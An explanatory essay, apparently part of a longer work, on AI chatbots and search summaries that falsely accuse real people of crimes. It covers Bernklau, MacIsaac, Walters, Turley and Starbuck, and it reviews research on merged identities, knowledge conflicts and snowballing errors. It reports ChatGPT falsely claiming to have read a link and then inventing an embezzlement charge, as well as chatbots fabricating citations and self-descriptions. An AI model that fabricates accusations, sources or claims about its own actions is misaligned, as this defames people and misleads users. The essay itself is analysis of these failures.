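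Part of that increase is automatic, because when the right answer is rare, a larger share of the possible wrong answers appear more often than it does. But GPT-J's wrong answers in the rarest group appeared, on average, in 26% of the documents about the subject, so the model clearly tended to choose words that often appear with the name. Relying on such pairings often works, since picking the answer of the right type that appeared most often with the subject was correct about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J was. The bias persisted in larger models, including GPT-4, and after fine-tuning.

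In these errors, GPT-J kept the relation "born in" but chose the wrong city. The errors about Bernklau and Hood differ in that the relation itself was wrong; ChatGPT, for example, kept Hood and the bribery but connected them wrongly. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), a different team from the one that studied knowledge overshadowing, describe an error closer to ChatGPT's in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma on invented facts in plain statements, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The models learned to associate the words without learning what the sentence asserts, so they gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is".

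Llama 3 8B answered 100% of direct questions about the new facts correctly, but only 58% of multiple-choice questions and 39% of questions that required combining two facts, so direct questions alone could miss the problem. Zhang, Li and Wu also trained it on text that conveyed each fact indirectly, in which the city's name appeared beside the right country no more often than other cities' names did. It then scored 99% on the multiple-choice questions and 93% on those that required combining two facts.

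If models learn news reports in the same way, one trained on "Hood exposed the bribery" might mostly learn that Hood and bribery go together. But the experiment used only 20 pairs of invented facts. A model that reads many differently worded accounts of a scandal should have a better chance of learning who exposed it. ChatGPT still got Hood's role wrong, possibly because accounts of people paying bribes are much more common than accounts of people reporting them.

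### Did Copilot misread web pages or use its weights?

Thorne attributes the Bernklau case to training, which is plausible, but retrieval explains more of the evidence. In Thorne's explanation, Bernklau's articles were presumably in the training text, so the words most strongly associated with his name were about crimes.

The best evidence comes from a test that Bernklau described to The Register. He typed in the name and home town of a criminal judge he knew, and Copilot named the judge as the offender in a sexual abuse case. The judge had convicted a psychotherapist in that case a few weeks earlier. If Bernklau's account is accurate, Copilot must have found the case on the web, because a model could hardly have learned about such a recent ruling in training.

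The address and telephone number also suggest retrieval, because models recall obscure facts poorly and a directory or the blog's contact page could have supplied both. The details of the defendants suggest it too, if they match real cases in the regional press. The frequent changes in the answers are weaker evidence, since sampling or Microsoft's attempts at filtering could have caused them.

Copilot's source links don't show where the accusations came from. The Decoder found that Copilot cited videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and that only the fourth link led to Bernklau. But these links seem to have accompanied the later, corrected answer, so they show only that Copilot could cite irrelevant sources.

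Copilot may also have used retrieval for some answers and not others. When The Register's reporter asked it for a list of his own articles, it first invented titles on subjects he had covered. When he repeated the request, it linked to real articles. Both explanations can also apply to a single answer. A search might return a few lines of a trial report with Bernklau's name above them but not his role in the trial, and the model might fill in that role from associations it learned in training.

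Microsoft's logs, if they still exist, would be the most direct evidence, because they could show which text Copilot had in its input when it accused Bernklau. Without them, someone with access to the same version of Copilot could ask about him with search switched off. If the accusations continued at the same rate, the model's weights alone would be enough to explain them.

A second test would replace Bernklau's name in the retrieved pages with an invented one, then ask the model about the invented reporter. The model could have no stored associations between that name and any crime. If it accused the invented reporter as often as it had accused Bernklau, it would be misreading the pages. A much lower rate would mean that something the model learned about Bernklau's name in training had contributed to the accusations.

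## Ashley MacIsaac: two people with one name

Martin Bernklau had written about the crimes that Copilot attributed to him. A search system can also attribute a crime to someone who has no connection to it, if the offender has the same or a similar name. This seems to have happened to Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who became famous in Canada in the 1990s.

MacIsaac was due to play on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Its leaders cancelled the concert after reading that he was a sex offender. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) traces the false claim to a Google AI Overview, the generated summary that often appears above Google's search results. The First Nation later apologised and told him he would be welcome to perform there.

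### The summary and the lawsuit

The news reports quote only fragments of the summary. MacIsaac said it listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*. It also described him as being on the national sex offender registry, for 20 years according to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). None of this was true. His only known criminal case was for possessing cannabis, and a judge gave him an absolute discharge in 2001.

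The Globe and Mail describes the summary as a blend of MacIsaac's biography and another man's. The summary therefore presumably included correct details about the fiddler, which would make it a partial-truth error, but the reports don't list those details.

Google's spokesperson replied that AI Overviews change frequently and that the company learns from problems, "like if our features misinterpret web content or miss some context". This general statement doesn't confirm what went wrong in MacIsaac's case. Reports conflict on whether Google apologised. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that MacIsaac said it had. But in the lawsuit he filed in Ontario in February 2026, he claimed that Google had never contacted him, apologised or made a full retraction, according to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026).

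MacIsaac asked for $1.5 million in damages. A 2011 Supreme Court ruling protects people who merely link to defamatory pages. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, told National Post that Google might struggle to rely on that ruling because an AI Overview is Google's own summary. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that MacIsaac ended the lawsuit on 29 July 2026 with a notice that gives no reason, so no judge will decide that question in this case. A trial might have forced Google to disclose which web pages the summary drew on.

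### Whose record was it?

The convictions apparently belong to a man in Newfoundland and Labrador. The Globe and Mail and Global News say he has the same last name as the fiddler. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* says he has "a similar name". Some later coverage went further, such as Futurism's *Fiddled With It*, which retells the Globe's story with a man who "bears the same name".

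The evidence supports mistaken identity, but it doesn't establish that the other man is also named Ashley MacIsaac. If he has a different first name, the mistake is worse, because the first name alone should have distinguished the two men.

MacIsaac said he later learned that the false claims came from online articles about the other man, so the mix-up most likely happened through retrieval. One of the Globe's searches is consistent with this. After Google removed the summary for MacIsaac's name alone, a search for his name plus a town connected to the other man still returned a statement that he had been "convicted of sexual assault". Adding the town would tend to bring up pages about the offender. National Post found that by May 2026 the AI Overviews for MacIsaac's name mentioned the earlier errors, and a search for the other man's offences produced a warning about the mix-up.

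A pending American lawsuit suggests that such a mix-up may not require a shared surname. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The television series "Black Bird" dramatises how Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison, so the life sentence may have been that man's. Keene's claims are unproven, but if that is what happened, the error would be closer to Bernklau's case than to a confusion of names.

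### True of somebody, false of everybody

Dick Hanley is a much better documented case of two people with one name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave the model Llama 2 13B passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Hanley. The model described a man who lived from 1936 to 1970. Those dates belong to two different Dick Hanleys on Wikipedia, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970.

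Each sentence passes a check because "Dick Hanley" can refer to a different man each time. The check establishes that

(some Dick Hanley was born in 1936) and (some Dick Hanley died in 1970),

but a reader takes the biography to mean that

some Dick Hanley (was born in 1936 and died in 1970).

The first statement doesn't imply the second. A checker that handles the claims separately tests only the first, however good its sources are.

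MacIsaac's summary only partly fits this pattern. If the offender has a different first name, "Ashley MacIsaac was convicted of sexual assault" isn't true of anyone, and a careful checker would reject it. But newspapers write "Mr. MacIsaac" after the first mention, and a checker that accepts this as a match for the full name could still approve the claim.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, with an average of 4.6 entries per name. For each name, a search program retrieved five passages of about 100 words. The researchers told a model to write an accurate biography from those passages alone. They left in the page titles, which sometimes give a hint such as "(Swimmer)".

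Some biographies combined three people. One described the explorer John Hemming, born in 1935, then gave him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. That biography scored 100% on FActScore, a common measure of the share of individual claims that a reference source supports.

### How D-FActScore works

Chiang and Lee's revised metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims before checking them. The checker first reads the answer without any outside knowledge and puts all claims that seem to concern the same individual into one group. It then finds the real person who best matches each group, and checks the whole group against that person's page only:

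D-FActScore = (1/n) × Σᵢ (claims in group i that page i supports)

Here n is the total number of claims in the answer, and page i is the page of the person who best matches group i.

Suppose two women are named Odile Marrowby. One is the vet from Pellinsea with two daughters. The other is an accountant who was convicted in 2016 of stealing £40,000 from an animal charity and spent three years in prison. A chatbot merges them into a biography of a criminal vet that contains eight atomic claims.

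| Claims in the answer | Number | Vet's page | Accountant's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, town, two daughters | 3 | Supports them | Does not support them |
| Conviction, year, sum, victim, prison term | 5 | Does not support them | Supports them |

FActScore counts a claim as supported if either page supports it, so the answer scores 8/8, or 100%. D-FActScore puts all eight claims in one group because the answer seems to describe one woman. The best match for that group is the accountant, whose page supports five claims, so the score is 5/8, or 62.5%. If the chatbot had written that there are two Odile Marrowbys and described each correctly, there would be two groups and the score would be (3 + 5)/8, or 100%.

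The 62.5% is a strange score for the vet. Because the metric uses the accountant as the best match, it counts the conviction as correct and the vet's job and daughters as errors. Someone asking about the vet would want the claims checked against her page, which gives 3/8, or 37.5%. A single crime taken from another person also lowers the score very little in a long biography. If a biography of the vet made twenty claims and only the conviction belonged to the accountant, it would score 95%.

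Chiang and Lee hired three people to score 300 biographies by hand, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. Each Llama biography appeared to describe one person but drew on an average of 1.7 people. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping different people's details separate. A developer who used only FActScore, the older metric, would have chosen Llama even though it merged more identities.

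These are old models, and ChatGPT already did fairly well at separating the people in its passages. Size alone made little difference in an automatic evaluation of all 500 names, where Llama 2 70B scored 86.4% on D-FActScore and the 13B version scored 86.0%. When a model wrote about only one of several possible people, it chose the one with the most Wikipedia page views in only 45–55% of cases, so being the best-known person with a name did little to stop a model from writing about someone else.

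The automatic version of D-FActScore is too lenient. On the same 100 Llama biographies, it produced a gap of 8.9 percentage points between the two metrics, while human scoring produced a gap of 16.4 points.

The reference source is a bigger problem for private people, because Wikipedia sorts facts into one page per person and the rest of the web doesn't. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with a LinkedIn profile and some academic pages under the same name. The checker must first decide which pages belong to the student, and it could make the same mistake as the model.

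### Memory against document, and document against document

When a chatbot searches the web, the sources behind its answer may contradict each other, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. A retrieved document can conflict with another document or with what the model learned in training. For example, the model may have learned that Marrowby is a vet, while a retrieved page describes her as an accountant.

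Experiments testing whether models follow their memory or a conflicting document have produced very different results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name, and models kept to their memory 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that contradicted their memory, and the models followed the passages 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with one swapped name may read oddly. Recent models can also follow a document over their memory. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from memory, but only 33.7% when it also had a highly plausible conflicting text.

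A model can also fail in the opposite way, rejecting a correct document because it contradicts what the model has stored. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work had found this in models with many parameters. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when the web page it retrieves is accurate.

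When asked about a private person, a model will usually follow a document rather than its memory. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on documents when they are less sure. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested how models handle two competing documents in different languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 79.5% of the time when it had the right answer stored in both languages, and 65.2% when it had it stored in neither. Under a harder arrangement of the question's language, the figures were 37.6% and 16.6%. A model that has stored nothing about the vet has little information with which to reject a page about the accountant.

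A well-known person is better protected only if the facts a model has stored contradict the page. A model may have stored a lot about MacIsaac's albums and concerts, but none of those facts would rule out a criminal conviction.

The same gap affects conflicts between documents. A careful system could notice that two birth years for Dick Hanley contradict each other, but "Odile Marrowby is a vet" and "Odile Marrowby went to prison" could both be true of one person. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures whether answers make confident claims when the evidence is divided, counting a conflict when one document supports a claim and another contradicts it. The vet's page is unlikely to mention that she has never been to prison, so a detector of this kind would probably find no conflict, although the pages describe different women.

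### Experiments with shared names

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests models on about 36,000 questions built from Wikipedia names that refer to more than one person, place or thing. It gives models a document about each and asks, for example, in which state "Judge Day" was born. A complete answer gives every judge's full name with the right state. A merged answer lists several states without explaining that they belong to different judges, and Lee and colleagues consider it the most problematic type. GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions when the prompt included worked examples, about 20 percentage points more than without them. *Who's Who* (2024) used the same idea to create conflicts about properties such as occupation and date of birth.

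Real search results also contain errors and irrelevant pages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made a test called RAMDocs by adding both to 500 of these questions. A typical question has two valid answers and five or six documents, one or two of which are false or irrelevant. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, the documents might give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a planted false date, 1998. The model should give only the first two dates.

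Wang and colleagues also tried a method called MADAM-RAG. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate their answers, and uses another copy to combine the results. This should stop a document about one person from affecting how the model reads a document about another.

| Model | AmbigDocs, all documents together | RAMDocs, all documents together | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
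|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

An answer fails if it omits one valid person or includes one false detail, so a score of 32.6% doesn't mean that Llama merged people in the other two thirds. An answer that described only the basketball player would also fail, even though it would accuse nobody.

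Two further tests of Llama are more relevant to MacIsaac. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of documents about one person from one to three and kept a single document about the other, accuracy fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the person with less coverage. When they added up to three documents with the same false answer, accuracy fell by 46%. Reports of one man's trial on several news sites could similarly outnumber a single page about his namesake.

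A single bad document can still mislead newer systems. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search and read many sources before answering. One misleading document reduced accuracy by 66.0 to 87.7 percentage points in the four models that did well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and it switched to the planted answer on 80.4% of the tasks it had previously solved. The test used false documents, whereas a report of a namesake's trial is accurate, but a model that attributes the report to the wrong person has no better reason to doubt it.

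### Checking identity first

A system can avoid much of this by working out who each document is about before it writes anything. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) gave five models pairs of records about people in the Mongol world. In five pairs, different people had exactly the same name, and no model got any of these right from the names alone. Given source material about dates, relatives and political setting, one model, Sol, separated four of the pairs and abstained on the fifth. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a database of facts drawn from a language model, with a separate step for deciding which entries refer to the same entity. Evaluators examined 100 pairs of entries that the database had kept separate despite their shared names, and found that each pair described two different entities.

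A simpler option is to ask the user. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects an expert's public work, runs one web search and one model call to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person before the tool gathers any sources.

This works only if the search results show more than one person. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to perform tasks such as cancelling the flight reservation of "Sophia Silva", and varied what the search showed when two reservations matched. The agents should have stopped to find out which one the user meant. The table gives the share of runs in which they went ahead.

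| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models never went ahead with the cancellation once they had any clear sign of a second Sophia Silva, but without such a sign they almost always cancelled the reservation they could see. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the lookup returned the wrong customer first.

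Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any agent. If everything it can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, it can't act less often when there are two unless it first asks the user. Writing a biography is a different task, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the vet has no web page and the accountant's trial was in the news. A search for "Odile Marrowby" then returns only pages about the accountant, just as it would if the vet didn't exist. A better model wouldn't help the vet unless it asked which Odile Marrowby the user meant or warned that the pages might be about someone else.

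### Does search cure partial-truth errors?

Search probably prevents many invented crimes, as it may have done for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. A model with a real page about someone is less likely to fill in a news template.

Answers to questions about supplied documents can still contain inventions. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found inventions in 12 of 40 such answers. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for Google's NotebookLM, but these figures are rough because each tool gave only 10 to 15 answers.

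Search also creates errors that a model relying on its weights would be less likely to make about a private person. For example, the model can give someone the wrong role in a correctly retrieved story, as with Bernklau, or merge two people's identities. Search also changes who is at risk. A news template can fit any name, but a merged identity requires a real offender with a similar name, so people with common surnames are at greater risk of this error than people with rare ones.

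A merged identity is also harder for a suspicious reader to reject than an invented crime. When noyb searched newspaper archives for Holmen's murders, it found nothing. But a reader who looked up the criminal vet would find a real report of Odile Marrowby's conviction, and a link under the answer might lead to it. The reader would discover the mistake only by noticing a detail that doesn't fit, such as an age or a photograph.

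On the other hand, a retrieved error is easier to trace. The operator of a search system can find the page behind a false claim and stop using it for the wrong person, without retraining the model. But it has to do this for every query where the system confuses the two people. After Google corrected the results for MacIsaac's name, adding the name of one town to the search brought the conviction back.

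## Mark Walters and Jonathan Turley: questions that already contain an accusation

A question that asks for an accusation can steer a chatbot even more strongly than the added town name did in Ashley MacIsaac's case. In two American cases from 2023, one user asked ChatGPT what a lawsuit accused the defendant of, and another asked for examples of sexual harassment by law professors. ChatGPT accused Mark Walters in the first case and Jonathan Turley in the second, though neither user had accused them of anything.

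### Mark Walters and the lawsuit that ChatGPT couldn't open

Walters hosts two radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the complaint and asked ChatGPT to summarise it.

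OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), its brief in the case that followed, quotes the chat log. The brief argues for one side, but the Georgia court's order of 19 May 2025 gives the same outline, according to the extracts in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). The exchange went as follows:

1. Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into a chat, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately.
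2. In a new chat he pasted only a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents.
3. He pasted the link again, with no other text. ChatGPT apologised, replied that it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it didn't name.
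4. He pasted the link a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. It answered yes, and this time it named the defendant as Mark Walters.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters. ChatGPT produced one, which gave Walters the job of treasurer and chief financial officer.

ChatGPT described the lawsuit correctly when its input included the text of the complaint. When it was given only a link, it had very little information about the case. The address contained the foundation's initials, the year and month, and the word "Complaint", and Riehl's question referred to a defendant who faced accusations.

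| Detail in ChatGPT's answers | True of the real lawsuit? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| There is a legal complaint | Yes | The link and the question |
| It involves the Second Amendment Foundation | Yes | The link |
| A defendant faces accusations | Yes | The question |
| Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, brought it | Partly, since he sued together with the foundation | Probably recall |
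| The defendant is Mark Walters | No, it was Ferguson | A real person with a real link to the foundation |
| Walters was its treasurer and chief financial officer | No | Invented |
| He defrauded the foundation and embezzled its money | No | Invented |
| The case number | No, it belonged to an unrelated case | Invented |

MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* names Gottlieb as one of those who brought the real suit. His name isn't in any of the prompts OpenAI quotes from before ChatGPT first mentioned him, so ChatGPT probably recalled who runs the foundation. It may have produced Walters's name in a similar way. Walters had served as a media spokesman for the foundation, so the two names presumably appeared together in the training text.

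ChatGPT described an embezzling treasurer first and then named Walters to fit the description, so the accusation probably didn't come from anything it had stored about him. Embezzlement by a treasurer is a likely subject for a lawsuit involving a charity and an unknown defendant.

Riehl had plenty of warnings. ChatGPT correctly declined to answer when he first pasted the link, but it answered when he pasted the same link again. When he asked for news reports about the case, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. Throughout, a notice under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl also knew that Walters had never managed the foundation's money. Within about an hour and a half he found that the story was false, and he never published it.

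### Why Walters lost

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, summarise the three grounds for the ruling. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI had acted negligently or with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Third, he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

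The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an invented embezzlement claim is always harmless. Riehl had the real complaint in front of him and had known Walters for years, and few people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have that much information. The court's reasoning about warnings applies more widely, because OpenAI shows them to everybody. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. It also notes that the court measured OpenAI's care against industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets itself.

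### Jonathan Turley and the trip to Alaska

The other user was Eugene Volokh, a law professor in California who was studying false statements by chatbots. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspaper articles. Pranshu Verma and Will Oremus reported the story in The Washington Post in April 2023.

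One of the five examples was Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT's answer placed him at Georgetown University and described a former student's complaint about his behaviour on a class trip to Alaska. It cited and quoted a Washington Post article from March 2018. Turley is a real law professor and a well-known legal commentator, but he teaches at George Washington University, which is in the same city. He had never taken students to Alaska, no student had accused him of harassment, and the newspaper had never published the article.

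Volokh concluded that three of the five examples were false, and his request for "at least five" may have contributed. If ChatGPT could recall only two real cases, it had to give fewer than he asked for or make up the rest. Nobody has established how many it could recall, and the real examples may also have been partly luck.

When the Post's reporters typed Volokh's question again, ChatGPT declined to answer it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, repeated the accusation and cited, among other sources, a newspaper column in which Turley had described how ChatGPT had falsely accused him. Unlike the article ChatGPT had cited, the column existed, but it contradicted the accusation.

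### How a question fixes the kind of story

The question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" left the kind of story open, but Riehl's and Volokh's questions largely settled it. Four questions involving an imaginary vet and her profession show how the missing part varies:

| Question | What it already contains | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Odile Marrowby? | A name | The kind of story and all its details |
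| What did Odile Marrowby go to prison for? | A name and a prison sentence | An offence |
| Which vets have stolen from charities? | A profession and an offence | Names |
| What does this lawsuit accuse the defendant of? (with a link the model can't open) | A lawsuit and a defendant | A name and an offence |

When asked the neutral question, a model invents a crime only if its answer turns into a crime report, which may be quite unlikely for any one name. The other questions already contain an accusation, so any direct answer reads like a crime report or a court document from its first words. To avoid naming a crime or a criminal, the model has to reject the question or say it doesn't know.

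Requests for examples also put different people at risk. Suppose a user asks for five vets who stole from charities, and the model recalls two real cases and fills the other three places at random from 300 vets whose names it can recall. Each of those 300 vets then has a 1 in 100 chance of being falsely accused in each answer, even though the user has never heard of them. In practice the chances wouldn't be equal, because models recall well-known people more easily, so Turley is a more likely victim than an obscure law professor. A question like "What did X go to prison for?" can attach an offence to anyone the user names.

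The people named in such lists are also unlikely to find out. Holmen and Martin Bernklau discovered the false claims by asking about themselves. Turley learned of the invented trip to Alaska from Volokh, and he could have asked ChatGPT about himself many times without seeing it.

A leading question doesn't force a model to invent an answer, and the chatbot initially refused to answer Riehl's. But each time someone repeats a question, the chatbot has another chance to answer instead of refusing, and a person who asks until it answers keeps the first answer it gives.

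### How an early error grows

Once ChatGPT had named Walters as the defendant, that statement became part of the text it was continuing. A paragraph about Walters then fitted the conversation better than an admission that no such paragraph existed.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues tested how readily models build on their own mistakes. (This is not the team that studied knowledge overshadowing.) They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on whether a number is prime, whether a set of flights connects two cities, and whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. They put the questions to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and to GPT-4.

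Both models started with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. This works poorly for such questions because a model has to produce that first word before it has tested any factors, traced any flights or checked any senators. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Whenever they were wrong, they went on to justify the wrong answer.

One question was whether a senator for New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. Hale did represent New Hampshire, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 about his education in a new chat, it said he had attended Bowdoin College. The question required a person who met two conditions, and GPT-4 named a real person who met only one. Similarly, Turley is a real law professor, but the answer he appeared in required one who had been accused of harassment.

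In new chats, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims in its justifications as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The correct answer to every check was no, so a model that tended to answer no would also have scored well. The Hale example is better evidence because GPT-4 named the right college. At least some of the false claims therefore contradicted facts that the model could recall when the earlier mistake was no longer in its input.

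Zhang and colleagues also tested remedies. Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less probable tokens more often, left the error rates about as high. Telling the models to think step by step worked much better. It eliminated the errors about senators and reduced them to at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flights. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, the model still made false claims that it could identify as false in a new chat. An early mistake in the reasoning led to further false claims, as a hasty "Yes" did.

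These results are from 2023 and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. By default, today's reasoning models work through intermediate steps before answering, so they should rarely fail these particular tests. It is less clear whether they are equally safe when writing about people. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts better when they reason first, which should let them reject someone like Hale. But reasoning can't recover a fact that the training text never contained, such as a private person's clean record. Zhang and colleagues suspected that errors also grow in open-ended writing, such as biographies, but their experiments didn't test this.

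The Walters chat looks like an example. After Riehl checked the story, he asked ChatGPT why its answer had nothing to do with the document. It replied that the document appeared to be "a genuine legal complaint filed by Alan M. Gottlieb against Mark Walters". By then the input contained several statements that Walters was the defendant, and only Riehl's objection against them. The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the original prompts again, word for word, and neither got the embezzlement story, according to OpenAI. This fits an error that grew within one chat, but chance differences between answers could explain it equally well.

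### Why quotations and sources follow

Both users asked for evidence, Volokh for newspaper quotations and Riehl for the paragraph about Walters. A model that has no such text in its input and can't recall any can either abstain or write something that looks right. Once its answer has accused somebody, it is less likely to abstain, because saying that there is no article would undermine the accusation.

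Models may add sources even when nobody requests them. Reporters seldom print an accusation without attributing it to a court, a complaint or a witness, partly to protect themselves from defamation claims. The accusations in a model's training text therefore often come with attributions, and "the complaint alleges" is a natural way to continue one.

A model learns the form of a citation much more easily than its content, as it does with crime reports, so it can produce a citation that looks correct. The Washington Post was a plausible source for a story about a law professor in Washington.

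The false case number in the Walters chat probably has a similar explanation. Courts number their cases in sequence, so an invented number in the right format will often belong to a real case. Someone who looked it up and found a real court file could be reassured if they didn't notice that it named different parties.

An invented source makes an accusation more persuasive but no more likely to be true. Inventing a source is also a separate error from making a false accusation. A chatbot can cite a non-existent article for a true claim, and Bing cited a real article, Turley's column, for a false one.

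### Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google

Invented sources are now part of a lawsuit about more recent models. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Adams (2026) set out the allegations in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* when refusing Google's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and no court has yet found that they are.

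Starbuck bases the claim on 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include these:

| Date in 2025 | What the AI allegedly stated about Starbuck |
|---|---|
| 14 August | At least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, harassment or assault |
| 15, 20, 21 and 27 August | He was involved in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 |
| 16 August | Accusations of stalking had led to a restraining order, a lawsuit and criminal charges |
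| 19 August | A court had convicted him of violating a restraining order |
| 19 August | His "confirmed criminal record" made him an unacceptable risk to children |
| 9 October | He had a conviction for assault from 2001 |
| 17 October | He had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment |

Google doesn't argue that any of the 22 statements is true. Starbuck also alleges that the AI made up the sources it gave for them.

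The stalking story appears to grow over four days, from accusations and charges to a conviction, then a conclusion about children that depends on the conviction. This could be the kind of growth that Zhang and colleagues studied. But the opinion doesn't include the questions that led to the statements or show which statements came from the same chat. A user who asked about Starbuck's criminal record would have supplied the crucial part of the story, much as Riehl did by asking about a defendant.

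The riot claim may have a more specific explanation. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had allegedly linked him to the same riot, and the two sides announced a settlement in early August, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes. News reports about the settlement therefore put his name next to the riot about a week before Google's first alleged statement about it. If Google's system retrieved and misread those reports, it made the same mistake Bing made with Turley's column. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the shooting or stalking claims.

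### The ruling of July 2026

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, shown actual malice or described any real damage. Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026, but held only that Starbuck might be able to prove these points later. The judge described the case as "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this part on ordinary rules.

Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams found it a poor guide because Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence of which warnings Riehl saw. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Walters never told OpenAI about the error before suing, whereas Starbuck alleges that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters and didn't know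 which claims they covered.

Some of the allegations rest on the AI's own statements about itself. According to Starbuck, it "admitted" that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted that both statements could be accurate, which was enough at this stage. Both are very weak evidence. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to a count of other users' conversations, so the precise number is most likely another confabulation. Google suggests that manipulative prompts produced the statement about bias, and a question that assumes a bias could well produce one.

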